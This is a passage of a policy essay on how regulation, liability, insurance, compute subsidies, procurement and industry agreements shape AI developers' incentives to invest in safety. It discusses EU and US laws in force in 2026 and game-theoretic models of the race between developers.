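The backfiring doesn't occur in Tsoy's model of travel agencies. Each agency aims for a certain total amount of safety data and supplies whatever the developer leaves out, so a minimum below that total changes nothing. In the table, a specialist who is free to choose adds 10 points no matter how many the developer has added, so the total falls when the developer does less. Tsoy's developer also negotiates its fee after the agencies can see how much safety it has supplied, while Laufer and colleagues' developer keeps a fixed share.

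Tsoy's assumption fits better when the two companies can do the same work, such as collecting examples of difficult questions. Laufer and colleagues' model fits better when each company can do work the other can't. For example, only the developer can remove papers on viruses from the training data, and only a hospital knows its own procedures.

### What European law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*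 (2026).

In June 2026 the EU's governments gave final approval to amendments that delay other parts of the Act, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The amendments didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so for now the EU regulates the developer more than the specialist, which is the safer arrangement in Laufer and colleagues' model.

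The amendments also banned "nudifier" apps, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The new prohibitions took effect on December 2, 2026. They give sellers a reason to refuse a user who wants a nude picture of a colleague, though that user may still turn to an open-weight model.

The European Commission can demand documents, examine a model and order its developer to reduce the model's risks. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). In September a Commission spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

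In the release race, the threat of withdrawal from the European market would deter a company much more than the fine. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $30 million, less than the $70 million it could gain by releasing first. If Europe accounted for a fifth of its sales, losing that market for a year would cost it up to $200 million.

Enforcement also depends on staff and information. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 employees just before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By early September, more than 30 companies had received such requests (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

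In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter from campaigners and researchers who complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to check those claims, including how much computing power a developer used and how its models performed in tests. Without such checks, a careless developer could gain an advantage over an honest one by making more optimistic declarations.

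### State laws in America

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish reports on their safety tests. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The law covers catastrophic risks, which MultiState (2025) summarises as incidents that injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.

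The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law and would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that is closer to California's law, according to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Developers above the same revenue threshold must register by January 1, 2027 and report incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

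These fines are tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic took in about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. The disclosures may matter more, because they help with the lemons problem. A bank that can't test for a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations can at least learn whether a supplier has had to report a serious incident.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, supports mandatory disclosure because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But if a company can be fined for breaking a published promise, it has a reason to promise less. Anthropic loosened its framework the month after California's law took effect, although competition explains that change better.

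The revenue threshold spares start-ups, but it could also miss a developer that gives its models away. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, have paid nothing for the Chinese models they use. The EU's threshold is instead based on computing power, and its rules cover models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 calculations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

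### Proposals in Congress

President Trump wants to stop states from making their own AI rules. In his executive order, he argues that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that many states have continued making rules anyway.

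That month, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the bill would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Buyers would learn more from regular audits than from a company's own framework. But if the audits were weak, states would have to wait three years to require better ones.

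In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board and penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to about $91 million. In the release race, a fine of that size would deter a company whose rival was testing, but not one whose rival had already released its model.

Anthropic has been circulating its own confidential bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision wasn't precise enough and would be rewritten.

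The November elections may change which of these ideas succeed. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk. Any bill that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass by early January will have to start again. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, which appear in state bills from Michigan to Massachusetts. A requirement to publish them is the least that developers could expect from a federal law, and the leading developers already do so.

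### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, so no official has to decide in advance which safeguards a model needs. Choi and colleagues' formula for how much the developer should pay works only if the developer can pay and victims can trace the harm. Askell and colleagues add that some harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in online sources, have no single culprit, and that courts may be too slow to influence developers if AI advances quickly.

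California lawmakers have moved away from liability. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the state sue developers over violations that led to serious harm. In 2025 its sponsor, Scott Wiener, turned to transparency and whistleblower protection (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the result was SB 53. People can still sue developers under ordinary law, but they must show who was at fault.

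Compulsory insurance would make developers pay every year for the risk of a rare disaster. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage, the insurer would need to charge at least $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance could save the developer $5 million a year, even if no customer valued it. But the insurer would have to know that the safeguard worked, and it has very few large AI accidents to learn from. If it charged every developer the same price, a careful developer would get no discount for its safeguards.

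### Cheaper computing for careful developers

Governments could also make safeguards cheaper, for example by subsidising the computing power developers need to make models both more capable and safer. SB 53 already calls for a public computing cluster, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Whether this helps depends on what developers do with the extra computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which each company divides its computing power between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everyone. The odds that a company avoids causing a disaster are

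$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

where $X_s$ is the computing power it spends on safety and $p$ is its model's performance. $A$ is how easy safety is to achieve, $\alpha$ is how quickly safety improves with computing power, and $\theta$ is how much harder it becomes to keep a model safe as performance rises. Performance grows in a similar way with the computing power spent on it, at a rate $\beta$.

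For example, a company might have odds of 9 to 1 against disaster, or a 10% chance of it, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 0.5. If the company doubles its spending on both performance and safety, that chance falls to about 8.5% when $\theta$ is 0.5 but rises to about 13.6% when $\theta$ is 2. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing makes a race between identical companies safer only if $\theta$ is less than $\alpha/\beta$, which is 1 in this example.

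They also ask which of two companies a government should help when one gets twice as much performance from the same computing power. Suppose the government can halve the price for either company, and either company can cause a disaster. When $\theta$ is low, helping the laggard is better, because a company that falls too far behind cuts corners. When $\theta$ is high, helping the leader is safer, because helping the laggard would put more pressure on the leader by making the race closer. When $\theta$ is very high, helping neither is safest.

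Subsidising the more careful company can fail too. Its rival may cut corners to keep up, adding more danger than the careful company can offset. When Jensen and colleagues measured caution by how much a company expected to lose in a disaster, subsidising the less cautious company was often better for safety. In their model, a very large subsidy to one company makes the race safe, since its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But the government would then be choosing the winner, and the subsidy works only if the winner doesn't also value having more powerful AI sooner.

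These results come from computer calculations for many combinations of values, not from proofs, and nobody knows the value of $\theta$ for real models. But they are a good reason to be wary of offering developers cheap computing without conditions. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer a discount only if it commits to a certain level of safety. As with a minimum standard, an official would still have to check that the developer met its commitment.

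### Governments as customers

A government can pay for safeguards that no private customer would buy, because it has reason to care about strangers as well as its own staff. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $2 and saved the buyer 50 cents, so private customers wouldn't buy it even though it saved other people $20. A health ministry could reasonably buy it. If the ministry required it from every bidder, a careful developer wouldn't lose the contract to a rival that charged less by leaving it out.

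Purchasing rules have less influence when the government is a small customer. No developer would redesign its main product for a contract that is as small a share of its revenue as the Pentagon's contract was of Anthropic's. A developer can also make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, so other customers may never get the extra safeguards. A government may also use its buying power to get safeguards removed, as the Pentagon tried to do.

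The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese open-weight models recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight alternatives. This would protect American developers, including those with strong safeguards, from some of their cheapest competitors. But the rule would depend on where a model came from rather than how safe it was, so a contractor could replace a Chinese model that had good filters with an American one that had none.

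There may still be good security reasons for the rule, since the committees worry about hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. But it isn't a good way to reward safeguards. Requiring the same tests of every model would reward them better and would also catch an unsafe American model.

### Market access and the Brussels effect

A developer that wants to sell in a large market has to follow that market's rules. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In 2019, Askell and colleagues worried that AI companies could avoid national laws by moving abroad, but a company that moves is still covered by the Act if it offers its model in the EU. It could stop selling there, but it would lose those customers to its rivals.

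Companies sometimes apply a strict market's rules everywhere because that is simpler than making two versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" because the EU often sets the strict rules. For AI, the effect probably depends on which safeguard the law requires.

Developers can easily vary filters by region. Suppose a stricter filter would cost a developer $5 in profit for each of its 20 million customers outside Europe, and maintaining a second set of filters would cost $10 million. The developer would save $90 million by using the strict filter only in Europe. Fable and Mythos show that this is technically feasible.

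Some safeguards are part of the model itself. If European rules led a developer to leave dangerous biology papers out of the training data, it would have to train a second model to offer customers elsewhere a version that included them. That could cost so much that everyone would get the safer model. Testing for European regulators could also affect other markets, because a developer that found a dangerous ability would know about it wherever it sold the model. However, it could still release the model elsewhere before finishing its work for Europe.

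A developer may also have to apply a rule to everyone because it can't tell which customers the rule covers, as happened to Anthropic during the export controls in June. Better identity checks would make it easier to limit a safeguard to the region that requires it, which would weaken the Brussels effect.

The effect is weakest for open-weight models. If a developer publishes a model's weights outside the EU, Europeans can often still download them. The Commission can act against a company that sells services in Europe based on the model, but a recall order can't delete the copies on people's computers.

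Rules can also spread because lawmakers copy one another, regardless of how companies design their products. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that New York's law "harmonizes directly" with California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom had called a blueprint for other states. Two similar laws are cheaper for a developer to follow than two different ones. But every state may copy the same weakness, such as fines that a large developer can earn back in minutes.

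### Agreements between competitors

Developers could also agree among themselves to keep certain safeguards. Askell and colleagues describe five conditions that make this easier:

- The companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

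Companies can improve some of these conditions themselves. Outside evaluators, like those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, would help companies trust each other because each could learn whether the others were keeping their promises. Companies could also limit their losses by agreeing to wait two weeks at a time rather than a year, so that they can stop waiting soon after a rival cheats instead of risking much of their market.

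Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because they usually hurt customers. In a price war, all the companies would earn more if they agreed to stop, but their customers would pay more. Askell and colleagues argue that a race to cut safety is different, since it harms the public as well as the companies. Developers could agree on a level of safety and still compete on everything else.

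That distinction works well for sharing tests or warning each other about new attacks, but it is much less clear for delays. If all the leading developers agreed to postpone their next models by six months, customers would have to keep using older products and might pay more for them, as they would under a cartel. Good intentions may not be enough of a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

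A law requiring the same delay from everyone would mostly avoid this problem, and competitors can generally lobby for one together. Developers that want to slow down therefore have another reason to ask for government help, besides the fear that a rival would break a private agreement.

### Whether the rules protect the public or the leading companies

Critics suspect that large companies ask for regulation to burden their competitors. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American developers are warning about risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

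Regulation can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, one with $100 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue would be about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, would spend 0.03%. Strict rules for open-weight models could have a similar effect, because their developers often earn nothing from each user and can't control what people do with the copies.

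Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expect the market for the most capable models to end up with very few companies, which could gain too much influence over their regulators. But they also note that a company with fewer rivals is under less pressure to rush and may invest more in safety. They recommend keeping the market open to newcomers while holding the most capable models to quality standards, including safety, much as governments regulate electricity companies.

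Whether a rule is good doesn't depend on why a company supports it. A large railway might have supported the 1893 brake law partly because smaller rivals would find it harder to afford, but the brakes would still have protected brakemen. The current AI laws fall mainly on large developers. California and New York exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their main duties, and the companies the Commission questioned in November were OpenAI and Anthropic.

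Anthropic's leaked bill doesn't fit the suspicion very well either, since a company that wanted to burden its rivals would more likely ask for expensive licences and broad powers to block models. The bill looks more like an ordinary attempt to get lighter and more uniform rules, which should also worry people who want stronger safeguards. The suspicion is more convincing for the proposal to bar Chinese models, because that rule would shield American developers from competition without requiring any safeguards from them.
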